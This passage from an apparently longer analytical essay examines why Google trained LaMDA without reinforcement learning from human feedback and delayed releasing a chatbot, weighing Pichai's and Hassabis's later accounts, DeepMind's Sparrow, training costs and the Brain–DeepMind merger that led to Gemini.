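The commercial explanation implies that Google would have hesitated to release even a flawless chatbot, but it never had one, so this is hard to test. The Decoder suggested that Google could escape the dilemma by releasing a commercial chatbot through DeepMind, at some distance from its main business. Google instead launched Bard under its own name and then ended DeepMind's separate status. This is weak evidence that protecting search wasn't Google's priority, at least after ChatGPT, though by then Google could hardly protect search by doing nothing.

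### Pichai's later account

On the 7 April 2026 episode of Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by the businessman John Collison, Pichai gave an explanation that connects the two decisions. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he said that LaMDA was in effect an early ChatGPT, and that Google had restricted it in AI Test Kitchen because "we didn't have an end-to-end version which was RLHF-ed". He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google couldn't have released it then. He added that a company used to measuring the quality of search results perhaps had a higher standard for what it would release.

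Pichai now named the lack of a particular kind of training as a reason for not releasing LaMDA. In 2022, he and Dean had talked about reputation and wrong answers, as though any chatbot would have had the same problem. His newer description agrees with the LaMDA paper, which includes no reinforcement learning from human feedback and reports that the model remained well behind people on safety.

Pichai's account has some weaknesses as evidence. He was speaking almost four years after the events, when the industry already knew that RLHF worked. The toxic version he remembered may not have had the safety filter that the LaMDA paper describes. He also didn't explain why Google had no RLHF version.

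Sparrow also counts against this explanation. When Google announced AI Test Kitchen in May 2022, Pichai's description could have been true of all of Alphabet. By September, DeepMind had a chatbot trained with RLHF but did not release it because of its flaws. So RLHF alone was not enough to get a chatbot released. It may not have been necessary either, because six months later Google opened Bard using a version of LaMDA that, as far as the published record shows, might not have been trained with RLHF.

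Hassabis remembers the period differently. According to The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*, he told the interviewer Cleo Abram that every major laboratory had an equivalent system at the time and OpenAI just shipped first. No published test compared Sparrow with ChatGPT. Hassabis had wanted to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it for science. He and Pichai can both be right if he meant the underlying language models, but they disagree if he meant finished chatbots, because Pichai thought Google's was not fit to release.

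### Labels that already worked

The reasons for LaMDA's training method have to be inferred mostly from the technical record. One is that labels and fine-tuning had improved every quality the researchers measured. A team that sees such gains has less reason to add a second training stage that is harder to run.

Results from other laboratories would not have changed the LaMDA researchers' minds. They published in January 2022, a month after WebGPT, which had benefited more from reranking than from reinforcement learning. GopherCite's results, published two months after LaMDA's, were mixed. On the evidence available when Google designed LaMDA, generating several replies and ranking them was a sensible choice, not obviously worse than reinforcement learning.

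Still, LaMDA's researchers did not give this as their reason, so it is an inference. They were also not entirely satisfied with the results, least of all with LaMDA's safety, which is some evidence against the inference. Reinforcement learning might have improved safety, as it later did with Sparrow, but Sparrow's results came out eight months too late to influence LaMDA.

### The cost of preference training

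The price of human labels probably didn't keep Google from using reinforcement learning, though the method also needs a reward model and a lot of computing. Google had already paid for human judgements on a large scale. By the lower of the two counts in the LaMDA paper, five people judged the quality of each of 61,000 turns of conversation, which makes 305,000 sets of answers. For InstructGPT's reward model, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and DeepMind's raters made fewer than 30,000 comparisons for GopherCite. Ranking several answers takes longer than answering three yes-or-no questions about one, as Google's raters did, but Google had collected many more judgements.

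Reinforcement learning also needed little extra computing. According to OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, it took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the extra stage added less than 2%. This leaves out failed runs and the engineers' time. The engineering was probably the harder part, since DeepMind had to fit five large networks into memory at once to train Sparrow.

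Sampling many answers costs the company money on every question. LaMDA's method had this recurring cost, which reinforcement learning can avoid. Suppose a reinforcement learning run costs as much as generating 100 million replies, and the alternative is to generate eight replies to each question instead of one. The seven extra replies per question would add up to 100 million after about 14 million questions, which a service that gets 10 million questions a day would reach on its second day. A company that cared mainly about running costs and expected many users should therefore have preferred reinforcement learning.

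Running costs affect the decision to release a chatbot. In February 2023, Thillien thought ChatGPT's answers were too expensive, inaccurate and out of date to threaten Google's search business. Google's choice of a lightweight version of LaMDA for Bard suggests that it was also concerned about cost. But cost is a concern for any large chatbot, and in the statements described here, no Google executive or former employee gives it as a reason for avoiding RLHF.

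### How late the proof came

Until 2022, nobody had shown that RLHF could make a product people wanted. DeepMind and OpenAI had used it for Atari games, simulated robots and summaries. The 2019 summarization experiments had mostly taught the model to copy sentences.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in early 2022, was the first strong sign that training on human feedback had commercial value. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company that can get better answers from a model about a hundredth of the size saves money on every answer. The comparison isolates the effect of training on human feedback quite well, but InstructGPT also learned from answers that people had written, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the improvement.

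ChatGPT, released that November, was much more convincing to executives, but it was much weaker evidence about the method because it also had a newer language model than GPT-3 and a simple chat window that anyone could use. Its success showed that people wanted such a product, but not how many would have used a version trained only on examples.

Hassabis told Fulterer that he knew systems like ChatGPT well but had not expected it to spread as it did. On Cheeky Pint, the investor Elad Gil remembered a quiet launch that OpenAI did not treat as important, and Collison said the reaction had clearly been a surprise. Pichai thought OpenAI may have had a hint that Google lacked. Through its work with GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, OpenAI could see people using its models to write code, where the improvement from one version of GPT to the next was perhaps more obvious than in ordinary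 language.

If a lack of proof kept RLHF out of Google's chatbots, Google should have adopted it soon after ChatGPT. The dates loosely fit, since Google was using RLHF in Bard within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes Bard's first version as a quick response built from what Google already had, including technology that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had worked on there. Adding a new training process would take longer than a launch like that.

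In the Swiss interview, Fulterer asked Hassabis whether Google's product would have the same components as ChatGPT, which she described as a lot of data and a system of rewards to steer the training. Hassabis didn't mention the rewards in his reply. He said that, as a researcher, he was a little disappointed that brute force with data and computing power gave the best results, but that his company would build on it too.

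### Two laboratories, then one

LaMDA and Sparrow came from different organisations, which may be the simplest explanation for their different training. Each group built on its own earlier work. DeepMind's alignment researchers had worked on learned rewards since 2017. The Brain team's work on chatbots had begun with Meena, whose developers asked people whether its replies were sensible and specific, and LaMDA's researchers extended that method.

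The two groups also had different goals. DeepMind built Sparrow to study how people can supervise AI through conversation, so its researchers focused on rules, adversarial probing and evidence for raters. Irving told VentureBeat that he was most excited about making the system safer, including by finding ways to give raters new information when a reply is better or worse than it looks. A team with that purpose can learn a lot from a chatbot without releasing it. Hassabis's talk of a beta shows that the purpose could change when the company needed a product.

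DeepMind had little commercial reason to push further. Its revenue came almost entirely from licensing its technology to other Alphabet companies, according to TechCrunch, as quoted by ETCentric. It also had many other projects. According to the publisher's description of Mallaby's *The infinity machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis, DeepMind never saw large language models as the only path to human-level AI, and ChatGPT therefore "blindsided" it. DeepMind hadn't ignored the technology, since it had built Gopher, Chinchilla, GopherCite and Sparrow by then. The word "blindsided" fits better with Hassabis's own statement that the public's reaction was the surprise.

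DeepMind and the Brain team were separate organisations, which only partly explains why a method might spread slowly between them. Anyone in the Brain team could read the joint paper that DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2017. Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow with LaMDA in detail, so DeepMind's researchers, at least, followed the other team's work closely. The Next Web described the two as camps that "had developed an internal rivalry", which could have made borrowing less attractive, though none of the people involved has said that it did.

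The merger ended this arrangement. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called it Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Pichai said that combining the teams and backing them with Google's computing power would speed up progress. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said it also aimed to develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly". The new unit's first big product was Gemini, which Google trained with RLHF.

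This timing is what one would expect if the old division had kept the methods apart, but it can't show how much the merger itself contributed. The teams had started on Gemini before the merger, and ChatGPT had alarmed Google almost five months before it. Google would probably have wanted RLHF in its next chatbot even if the two laboratories had stayed separate.
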